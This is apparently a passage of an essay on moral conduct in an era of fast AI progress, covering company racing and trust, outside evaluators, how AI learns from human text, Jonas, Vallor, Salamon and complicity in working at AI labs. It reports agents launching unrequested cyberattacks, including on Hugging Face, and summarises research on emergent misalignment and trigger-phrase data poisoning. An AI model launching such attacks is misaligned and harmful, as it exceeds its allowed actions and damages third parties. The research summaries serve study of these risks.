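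Longtermists can reply that some long-term effects, such as those of extinction, are foreseeable. An engineer with a specific plan, such as fixing a known flaw in her company's safety tests, is less clueless about the long-term effects of her work than one who just hopes to be useful, so she has less reason to set the far future aside.

Fast change makes prediction harder, which favours some kinds of good conduct more than others. If an engineer visits her father on Sunday, he enjoys the visit that day, whatever happens with AI in 2029. Honesty often brings a disadvantage now and benefits years later, when people have learned to rely on it. If she can't foresee those years, she loses part of the practical case for honesty, though anyone she lied to would still have good reason to object.

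### Can rivals believe each other?

Honesty could also become more valuable if AI companies are racing each other. Suppose two companies both fear that the race will end badly. Each scores slowing down together at 10, racing alone at 8, racing together at 4, and slowing down alone at 0, because its rival would then win. Both would prefer to slow down together, but a company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 10p from slowing down and 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will keep its word, both will race, but at 70% both will slow down.

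In a race like this, a slightly better reputation for keeping promises could change the outcome. AI companies have published safety promises since at least 2023, and two rivals made new ones in September 2026, beginning with Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

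Amodei proposed that each frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

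Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier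 that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

OpenAI's programme came a month later, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

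In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, as any real employee could. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He may have a grudge, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

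Altman has therefore kept only part of his pledge so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short. He notes that OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

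Anthropic's own record is mixed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, largely to protect trade secrets. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it reached the third. It then released a third-level model without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy in the meantime. In 2026, it also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rival could reasonably conclude that both companies keep some of their commitments and change others when they become inconvenient.

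More trust might not be enough, however. If racing alone scores 12 instead of 8 in the example, each company does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. Two perfectly honest companies would then announce that they were going to race, and it would take a law or a penalty to stop them.

Companies can also replace some trust with checks. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to make developers pause when a model proves dangerous. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a single auditor test everyone's models, or be required by law to pause. A company that barely trusted its rivals might still accept an auditor or a law. Amodei similarly wants evaluators so that others can verify later promises to slow down. In November 2026, he proposed legislation that would cover evaluators and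 set speed limits on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But people still have to trust the evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own.

Governments may refuse to help slow AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

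Short timelines can make people less honest. Suppose a company earns an extra $1 billion a year because people trust it, and could make $3 billion once by breaking its word. It would lose money by doing so if it expects to be in business for ten more years, but gain if it thinks AI will change everything in two. People who keep their word only to protect their reputations therefore have less reason to do so when they think such a change is near. That is also when rivals most need to believe each other, so someone who would keep her word anyway becomes more useful to everyone else.

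Few people will negotiate between AI companies, but AI may make trust more valuable in families too. Criminals already use cloned voices to ask people's relatives for money. The engineer's father might get a call in her voice asking for $5,000 by tonight. He is safer if they have already agreed on how to handle such calls, and if she has been honest with him for long enough that a strange request sounds wrong. That sort of trust takes years to build, so she has to start well before any such call.

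### Habits that may outlast the change

Rules people settle early can long outlast the reasons for them. In 1787, the delegates who wrote the United States Constitution gave every state two senators, largely to satisfy the small states. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has more than 65 times as many as Wyoming. Each state still has two senators because the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent.

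Some people think the arrival of AI is a constitutional moment, a period when a society has to renegotiate its basic rules. It must decide which choices to leave to machines, whether people should disclose that AI wrote a message, and how to treat AI systems that might have feelings. If the answers last for generations, good conduct now would matter more than in a quieter decade.

Attitudes, like written rules, can last a long time. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) studied German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death in 1348–50. Nearly six centuries later, attacks on Jews were more common in those towns than elsewhere, and the Nazi party won more votes. But the link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many studies of this kind overstate how certain their results are, because neighbouring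 places resemble each other for many reasons. If trade and newcomers wear down old attitudes, rapid technological change might do so too, and this decade's habits could then be less durable than most.

It also isn't obvious that we should want our habits to last. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, expects values to change dramatically over long periods and fears that AI might stop this by locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. The delegates of 1787 also agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. This gave slaveholders extra power, and the country abolished the rule only after a civil war. Our own rules may contain errors as bad, so a habit of admitting mistakes would probably help our descendants more than most of the rules would.

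Private people can do little about the largest of these choices. The 1787 convention had 55 delegates in a country of nearly 4 million people, or about one in 70,000. Outside the convention, critics in the states did get Congress to propose a bill of rights in 1789, but they did it by organising, and being honest and kind to their neighbours wouldn't have been enough.

One person can make more difference in a small group than in a large one. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) asked people in online groups of 20 to 30 to agree on a name for a person in a photograph. After each group had settled on one, the researchers added people who kept insisting on another. These people usually won the group over if they made up more than about a quarter of it, and usually failed if they made up less. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, so the sixth might change the outcome, whereas a quarter of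 a country of 340 million is 85 million. Moral habits are probably harder to change than names, because people give up nothing when they switch names.

So the engineer could help decide whether her team labels AI-written reports, or whether her family leaves a machine to keep her father company. At the AI company, she might also meet the few people who write the documents that set out how its models should behave, and whose role is about the closest today to that of a delegate at the convention.

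### What AI systems learn from people

People's behaviour may also have lasting effects because AI systems learn from what people write. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. When the researchers asked the new model a handful of selected questions about other subjects, about 20% of its answers were harmful. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned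 something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as a bad way to write code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In some of their models, up to 40% of answers were harmful. Researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model on a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect.

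One person's comments online, cruel or kind, are unlikely to change future AI much, because they make up a tiny share of the training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A person who publishes a million words, about as many as in ten novels, supplies roughly 1.3 million tokens, or about one ten-millionth of the total. The insecure code had such a large effect because it made up all of the fine-tuning data. Companies also filter their training text and train the model's behaviour separately afterwards. Most kindness, such as the engineer driving her father to the optician, is never written down, so models can't learn from it.

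A tiny share of a large influence might still be worth something. If a billion people use a model, and a writer has one ten-millionth of the influence on how it treats them, that is like having all the influence on how it treats a hundred people. This assumes that influence is proportional to the amount of text, which isn't always true. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a third of what our million-word writer publishes. This works because nothing else in the training text contradicts it. Honesty and kindness already appear throughout that text, along with lying and cruelty, so one more example of any of them changes little.

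What people write about AI itself may matter more. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on extra documents in which AI systems behaved well, and the models' misalignment score on the researchers' tests fell from 45% to 9%. But the researchers generated those documents for the experiment and decided how many to include, a choice only a developer can make.

People who prepare training data can each supply a much larger share of it than people who post online. A contractor who writes 600 of 6,000 fine-tuning examples supplies 10% of them, about a million times the share of our million-word writer. If he makes up medical answers out of boredom, he could harm people he will never meet.

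### Ordinary people and insiders

For most people, then, the nearness of AI makes ordinary good conduct only a little more important. If the engineer's father promises to feed a neighbour's cat, keeping his word won't slow down a race between companies or improve a model. He should feed the cat for the reasons he always had. He knows as little about the far future as anyone else, so he shouldn't neglect the cat because of a guess about what will happen. His neighbour may also come to value a trustworthy person next door more than before.

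Executives, evaluators and the people who train models have much stronger reasons to be careful than most people do. If they lie, they could hide a danger from the public or persuade a rival to race. They may also decide how a model behaves toward millions of people. Some also have a say in rules that could last for generations.

The engineer would join this group if she took the job. Her honesty would matter more there than at the hospital firm, but she would be breaking a promise to her father to start work that depends on people believing her. She could first ask him to release her from the promise, as long as she is prepared for him to say no.

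## Are inherited moral rules adequate to new technology?

The engineer's rules about promises and lies are thousands of years old. People developed them for dealing with relatives, neighbours and traders, and they still work well between a daughter and her father. They are less useful for deciding what a company may release to a billion people, or whether a machine may keep an old man company in his daughter's voice.

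### Jonas and the reach of our actions

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, that no earlier ethics was adequate to modern technology. He had made the same case in a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*.

In his account, earlier moralists assumed that the human condition would never change, that people could readily tell what was good for them, and that an act affected only people nearby and only in the near future. "Love thy neighbour" and "instruct your child" both concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other. Farmers and fishermen didn't wonder whether they might ruin the soil or empty the sea, since both seemed inexhaustible. Acting well therefore took no special expertise. Kant thought anyone of ordinary intelligence could work out their duty without science. Nobody blamed a person for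 the remote effects of a careful, well-meant act.

Jonas thought technology had ended all this because its effects add up, often can't be reversed, and reach people who aren't born yet. A commuter who drove to work in 1972 did no noticeable harm to anyone, but hundreds of millions of commuters together changed the atmosphere. Checking whether each of them had treated their neighbours decently would not reveal the problem.

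Jonas kept the old rules for daily life and added a new one, that we should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He didn't think Kant could supply this rule, because Kant's test is whether you could will that everyone act as you do without contradicting yourself. Jonas argued that a generation could decide to live splendidly and be the last without contradicting itself, even though the choice would be terrible.

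The word "genuine" means that survival alone isn't enough. Jonas worried about schools that might drug children to make them attentive, and about people who might get happiness from electrodes in the brain. He also worried about very long lives, because a population in which few people die can have few children without growing. A constant population of 8 billion has about 100 million births a year if people live to 80 on average, but fewer than 6 million if they live for the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation. Jonas suspected that a world with so few newcomers would lose something, since only the young see things for the first time. He admitted to a bias here and said he was mainly pointing out a choice that no earlier ethics had had to consider.

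### When forecasts disagree

Jonas expected our ability to predict technology's effects to lag behind our power to cause them, so people would often have to act on conflicting forecasts. He advised giving more weight to the worse forecast, and called this approach the "heuristics of fear". Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, quotes him as telling us "to give ear to those that warn" of catastrophe.

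Jonas had two main reasons. The first was that evolution makes small changes, so mistakes can be corrected, while technology makes large ones and leaves little time for correction. The second was that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity. He allowed that a statesman might risk his whole nation to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

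Suppose some experts expect a new AI system to cure cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, while others see a 2% chance that it will kill everyone. A 2% chance of 8 billion deaths is 160 million expected deaths, as many as cancer causes in 16 years. Someone who counted only people alive today might launch the system if the cure would otherwise take 30 years to find. Jonas would refuse to risk human extinction for the cure, because humanity can survive without it.

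Hans Jonas accepted that people who took his advice would sometimes prepare for disasters that never came. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his reply that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards.

The obvious objection is that such caution forbids much beneficial change. If the risk in the cancer example were one in a million instead of 2%, the expected loss would be 8,000 people now alive, fewer than cancer kills in a day. Jonas's rule seems to forbid the cure even then, unless he sets a probability below which a risk can be ignored.

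Doing without a technology can also be dangerous. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years and replaced part of it by burning more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated the cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict rule of precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, because someone can describe a disaster that each might cause. Building an AI system might kill everyone, but not building it might allow an engineered virus that the system would have stopped to do the same.

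The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defended a narrower rule. He would decide by the worst case only when we can't assign reliable probabilities, we care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Advanced AI arguably meets the first and last conditions. It meets the second for a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country who is content with life, but not for someone with cancer. Much of the disagreement about applying Jonas's rule to AI is therefore about how badly we need what AI might bring.

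Jonas's caution also has troubling political implications. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, writes that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, which many governments now use to justify acting against serious environmental threats before the science is certain. But Jonas also wondered whether only a benign tyranny, or a "noble lie" told to the public, could make people consume less in time. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as warnings meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily while they still can.

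Jonas offers the engineer little guidance about her promise. He addressed his new rule to governments rather than private people, whose separate acts are too small to threaten humanity. He left promises to the old "neighbour" ethics. He might have more to say to her as a voter. He also admitted in the 1972 lecture that he was stuck, because he thought modern science had undermined the idea of objective values just when people most needed them to control what science had made possible.

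### Training character for an unclear future

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also starts from our ignorance of the future, but she would rather train people than give them a new rule. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she points out that Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their students' children would face much the same moral problems as their parents had. We can't assume this because new technologies arrive and combine too quickly for us to see what living with them will be like, a condition she calls "acute technosocial opacity".

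Vallor thinks the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects undermines both fixed moral rules and the calculation of consequences. Suppose that in 2004 someone wondered whether it was right to post photographs of her friends online. To work out what would happen if everyone did it, she would have needed to foresee that companies would use billions of such pictures to build face-recognition software. A consequentialist would have needed to foresee that too, and then estimate how much good and harm the software would do.

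Vallor wants moral education to prepare people for technologies that no one can foresee yet, much as a medical school prepares students for future treatments by teaching them to examine patients carefully and to change their minds when the evidence changes. She describes twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, courage, empathy, care and flexibility. She keeps the old names but adapts each virtue to life with technology. Humility, for example, includes admitting how little we can predict or control what we invent, and care means being willing and able to meet other people's needs in person. As in Aristotle's account, people acquire these virtues through practice, self-examination and the example of people who already have them.

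Suppose the engineer has to leave her father alone for the winter, and a company offers her a system to look after him. A camera would detect falls and call an ambulance. For another $20 a month, a companion program would chat with him every evening in a copy of her voice. The rule against lying doesn't clearly settle whether she should buy the companion, since he would know at the start that it was a machine. She also can't calculate what a year of these conversations would do to him, because nobody has been having them for long.

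Vallor's virtues give the engineer some things to look for. If she has empathy, she'll notice that his memory is getting worse and that by February he may think he is talking to his daughter. Honesty would then require more than having told him once in November. Self-control would make her suspicious of her own relief at not having to phone. In her discussion of care robots, Vallor argues that looking after people is one of the main ways we learn empathy, so a carer would also lose something if a machine took over all of the work. But Vallor also thinks a machine can help an exhausted carer keep caring. So the engineer would probably accept the camera, decline the voice and keep phoning him herself.

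Another conscientious daughter might choose differently. If her father were lonely every night and enjoyed the program, refusing it could seem more squeamish than caring. Virtue ethicists generally accept that good people can disagree about such a case, but that disagreement means Vallor's method offers less guidance than a rule would.

John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, raised some difficulties with Vallor's book after reading about 65 pages, and he called them provisional. He agrees with Vallor that abstract principles are hard to apply when the future is unclear, though he thinks they still help us know what evidence to look for. But he finds it odd to seek help with new technology in the ethics of ancient Greece, China and India. Vallor answers that these traditions share a thin core, including the ideas that people can flourish, that some people are worth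 imitating and that virtue takes practice. She adds virtues that suit our practices, such as working with people all over the world.

A second difficulty is that the shared core includes a fairly stable human nature. Vallor writes that people have always needed family, friends and community to flourish. Danaher replies that Vallor has replaced fixed principles with a fixed human nature, which technology may also change. If people could edit their own desires and moods, they couldn't use those desires to find out what was good for them. If brain implants joined many minds, there might be no separate person left to train. Both possibilities are remote, so the engineer can safely assume that her father will still want company next year.

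Danaher also asks how people who practise a virtue can know they are improving. An archer can see whether she hits the target. A person practising care needs some standard to judge her efforts by, such as whether she causes less suffering or respects what her father wants. Danaher thinks she'll have to get that standard from the abstract principles that Vallor hoped to rely on less, and he concludes that we may need both virtues and principles.

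Fast change makes this last problem worse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular and they quickly find out whether they were right. Experienced firefighters and nurses often work in these conditions, while stock pickers don't. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of old people has probably learned to tell when one of them is lonely, but nobody has had the same chance to learn how talking machines affect old people over ten years. Vallor's virtues are therefore likely to help less in the unfamiliar situations her argument is about than in new situations that resemble old ones.

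### Building new moral rules

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, thinks people can build new moral rules when the old ones are inadequate. Her essay *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) takes its title from programming, where design patterns are standard solutions to common problems. Programmers use them to keep a large program simple enough for someone to understand. Without these patterns, programmers get "spaghetti code", in which any change may break a distant part of the program.

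Salamon thinks society works in a similar way. Many attempts to change it backfire. An assassin may strengthen the cause he hates, and she suspects that efforts to reduce the risk from AI have often increased it. Yet some results are easy to predict. If she wants tea, she can buy some. This works because people long ago settled who owns what and taught each other not to steal, so her plan for the tea doesn't conflict with anyone else's. In her view, moral rules not only tell us which acts are good but also make human affairs orderly enough for us to foresee what our acts will do. If she is right, calculating consequences case by case is hardest where people have dropped the rules.

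Salamon gives the example of a postal service whose founder wants it to keep delivering letters well for decades. He gives it a purpose that everyone can understand, promotes people for good work, lets many people check the delivery times and protects anyone who reports fraud. Postal workers can then benefit themselves by doing their jobs well. Without such rules, Salamon expects managers to build up their own power while the letters arrive late.

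People test these rules as they use them. A child who is told to tell the truth so that others will trust her can later see whether they do. People can also make new rules. Salamon's main example is "don't drink and drive". She gives much of the credit for it to Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a Californian woman founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Before the campaign, trying to take a drunk friend's car keys would start a quarrel. Afterwards, a person could say that friends don't let friends drive drunk, and most people would take his side. Having a designated driver also gave everyone a way to get home. Harvard researchers spread that idea in the United States from 1988, partly by persuading television writers to include it in their scripts.

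The share of American road deaths that involved a drunk driver fell from 48% in 1982 to 28% in 2019. The slogans don't explain the whole decline, because states also raised the drinking age and lowered the legal limit for alcohol. But voters probably wouldn't have supported those laws if they had still thought of drunk driving as bad luck.

Salamon also counts "earning to give" as a well-made moral idea, because it lets someone in finance immediately see how her work could help others and so do it wholeheartedly. But Bankman-Fried was earning to give when he committed fraud, so an idea that helps people work wholeheartedly may not keep them honest.

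### A rule against building dangerous AI

For AI, Salamon proposes a rule that if most experts think something has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, we probably shouldn't let companies build it. She finds this almost obvious, but notices that even she has trouble caring about it wholeheartedly.

Whether the rule already applies depends on how experts are asked about the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The condition that "most experts" agree was therefore met on at most one wording of the question. A reader of Salamon's essay suggested a broader rule, that companies shouldn't be free to impose even small risks of enormous harm. That rule would avoid the dispute over the 10% threshold, but it would be open to the objection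 raised against Jonas, that it forbids too much.

Salamon thinks people hesitate because the rule conflicts with others they value. One is that we shouldn't let governments control technology and research, in case they become tyrannical. Others are that we should side with progress and with people getting what they want, and that we should take seriously any technology that might save billions of lives. She also includes the rules that we shouldn't try to control everything ourselves when we could cooperate with others, and that we should get to know a strange new intelligence before deciding to fear it, unless it is immediately dangerous.

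Salamon thinks it would be harmful to put survival first and make the other rules give way, though this would be simpler. A movement that stopped worrying about tyranny would make tyranny more likely, and people who wanted power for other reasons could use AI safety as an excuse to seize it. Those who hate tyranny would oppose the movement, including some who might have agreed with it about the danger. Its own members would also work less well, because each would partly share their opponents' doubts.

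She recommends looking for "bridging" rules, which tell people what to do when two good rules conflict. Jewish law forbids work on the Sabbath but requires people to break the Sabbath to save a life. Many people who value honesty accept white lies within narrow limits. A country that sends soldiers to die is expected to honour the dead and look after the wounded, so that it can defend itself and still treat lives as precious. These bridging rules let people who care most about one rule trust those who care most about the other.

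Salamon doesn't offer a finished bridge for AI, but she praises a 2022 essay by Grace that argued for slowing AI down and explained how people could support this without favouring tyranny or violence, or falling out with friends at AI companies. A commenter suggested that a bridge should have built-in limits, so that supporters could tell when somebody had hijacked their cause. For example, a law might ban only the largest training runs, expire after three years unless legislators renewed it, and let companies challenge it in court. A government that then tried to use the law to read people's messages would clearly have broken the deal. These limits wouldn't satisfy everyone who fears government control, but they would give those people specific terms to hold the government to.

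### Does it take a disaster?

One commenter doubted that better moral design would have made much difference in the past. He argued that people had good evidence against cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals long before they agreed to restrict them, and that they agreed only after enormous and visible damage. Even the rule against drunk driving, he said, caught on only after the accident statistics had become undeniable. He blamed the delays on ordinary disagreement, a lack of overwhelming evidence, and the difficulty democracies have in acting when a few companies profit from harm spread over everyone. Others replied that a rule like Salamon's would have helped people respond sooner, and that the tobacco and lead industries had spent money to create doubt.

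The history supports the commenter on tobacco and lead. Several workers died making the additive for leaded petrol in 1924, but the United States didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s. Ozone is a poor example for him, though, because the response was much faster. Two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Cheap substitutes made the ban easier, and no such substitute exists for advanced AI.

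Visible harm isn't always enough either. In 1847, after Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, the death rate among new mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. The hospital later declined to renew his post, and most doctors rejected his conclusion. Salamon suspects they had no way to admit that respected colleagues had been killing patients without treating those colleagues as monsters. Gustav Michaelis, one of the few who believed Semmelweis, killed himself, probably out of guilt. If doctors had had a moral rule for owning up to innocent but deadly mistakes, they might have accepted the evidence and saved more lives.

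The commenter is probably right that Salamon's rule won't persuade most people until some visible harm has occurred. For AI, that means hoping for survivable accidents that are serious enough to persuade people. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for a slowdown, so smaller accidents may already be having this effect. It would be most useful to have a good rule ready in the weeks after such an accident, when a frightened public might otherwise accept whatever the government proposed.

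Another reader complained that the rule gives an ordinary person nothing to do. Somebody at a party can take a friend's keys, but nobody can stop an AI company that way. The reply was that some moral rules only help people notice that something is wrong, and that people then have to work out a remedy together.

### How far ahead can we reason?

Jonas wanted people to consider the whole future of humanity, but Lazar thinks we can usefully reason only about part of it. He calls the limit the technological horizon. Within it are the futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and the society that will use it. For these futures, he recommends asking what would happen if AI gained a particular ability, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

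The engineer can ask, for instance, what would follow if AI agents could reliably manage an old man's bank account. They might pay his bills on time, steer him towards their operator's products, or hand his savings to a clever fraudster. She can already ask the bank what protections it plans, without knowing when such agents will arrive. Trying to work out what people will owe one another after their minds have merged would waste her time, because she lacks nearly every fact she would need.

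Lazar gives an example of foresight that worked. Researchers showed early on that software trained on past decisions would discriminate against minorities if companies used it carelessly, and he thinks their warnings are a large part of why it has done less damage than they feared. He also lists failures, such as the prediction that fake text from language models would by itself destroy democracy. Those who made it considered what the technology could do but forgot that people and institutions would respond to it.

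He thinks transformative AI is probably near enough for its ethics to be worth working out now, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree and that, if they are right, there is little point in doing so. If it arrives in the next decade, it will probably resemble today's systems, come from today's leading companies and enter a society much like ours, which makes near timelines easier to reason about than distant ones. An engineer who expects such AI in 2031 can assume that her town will still have roughly the same hospital, banks and courts, which she could hardly assume about 2080.

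Jonas and Lazar disagree about what to do when we can't foresee where a technology will lead. Lazar says that we can influence purely hypothetical systems only by stopping all AI research, and he treats this as a reason to concentrate on nearer ones. Jonas thought that not knowing where our power might lead was itself a reason to hold back. Lazar's advice is more useful to someone designing a product next year. But if a company is about to do something irreversible, its inability to foresee the results is a poor excuse for going ahead.

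### New principles or new applications?

Jonas is the only one of the four who clearly sets out to change moral principles. He said that technology had created duties for which earlier ethics had no principles. Whether he was right depends on which earlier ethics one has in mind. A utilitarian already counts everyone an act affects, whenever they live, so she needs only new facts to conclude that pollution or AI could be a grave wrong. A follower of Kant, or of "love thy neighbour", may have to add a principle. Jonas also thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, which is new even to utilitarians.

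Vallor changes the method more than the principles. She wants people to rely less on rules and calculation, but Aristotle or Confucius would recognize the honesty and care she asks for. Salamon's new rules likewise serve old purposes. "Don't drink and drive" applies the ancient rule against endangering other people to cars, and her rule about AI companies works in much the same way. Lazar mostly limits which applications we should try to work out in advance, although he expects that principles based on human equality may fail if AI creates new kinds of persons.

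Most of this is therefore the modest kind of moral change, in which the same principles apply to new facts. That change is demanding for legislators and AI companies, who have had few inherited rules for decisions that could affect everyone alive. It is less demanding for the engineer as a daughter. She may need to learn how a cloned voice could harm her forgetful father, but none of these writers gives her a reason to think that her promise to him no longer binds her.

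## Is it right to work for a company that builds frontier AI?

If the engineer's father releases her from her promise, she still has to decide whether she should join a company that she thinks might help to kill everyone. She could tell herself that the company will build its models with or without her, and that someone less careful would take the job if she didn't.

Bernard Williams, who wrote about the man rescuing his wife, imagined an older chemist making a similar argument in a 1973 essay that teachers often reprint as *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to work, which puts a damaging strain on the whole family. The older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes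 such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does, and that a rival who wants the job would pursue the research with much more zeal.

A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought many of us would wonder whether that is right. To see why, it helps to consider separately how George would affect the world, what share he would have in a wrong, and what the job would do to his convictions.

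Replaceability, the fact that someone else would do much the same job if one refused it, concerns only George's effect on the world. It favours his taking the weapons job because he would be bad at it, and he slows the weapons down only if he achieves less than his rival would. An AI company, however, offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best. If the work is harmful, an engineer who accepts will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have done, unless she secretly works badly and deceives her colleagues every day.

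80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide for people who want to do good with their careers, makes the same point about job offers. It adds that the high salaries suggest AI companies are short of talented people, so one more good applicant probably means more work gets done. It also appeals to the common-sense view that if you believe a job does harm, you have a strong reason not to do it, even if somebody else would.

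That reason is about complicity, which means moral responsibility for a wrong that others commit and one contributes to. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, and no airman could identify a death that he alone had caused. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would have been responsible for the destruction. Kutz concludes that people are responsible for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. On his view, George would share responsibility for the weapons even if the rival would have produced more of them.

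In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes, what she knew or should have known, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps controlled by the killers, who used some of the aid to rebuild their forces. Some agencies left, while others stayed because hungry families needed the food. An agency could be right to stay and still be complicit. A researcher at an AI company could see her job this way, and accept that she owed something to the people it put at risk even if joining was the best thing she could do.

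*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of university course notes, separates two complaints in Williams's essay. One is that utilitarians hold George responsible for what other people do. The other, which Williams stressed more, is that George couldn't think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. If he has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever a rival's plans change which choice has the best consequences, he is no longer acting on his convictions.

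The obvious reply is that George keeps his conscience clean while his children, and anyone the rival's weapons kill, suffer the consequences. This reply gets stronger as the number of victims grows. Acting with integrity can also mean different things for different people deciding whether to work for an AI company. An engineer who has campaigned against the companies for ten years would have to give up a central commitment to join one, but a researcher who has spent as long trying to make AI safe might betray her convictions by staying away.

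### Comparing herself with her replacement

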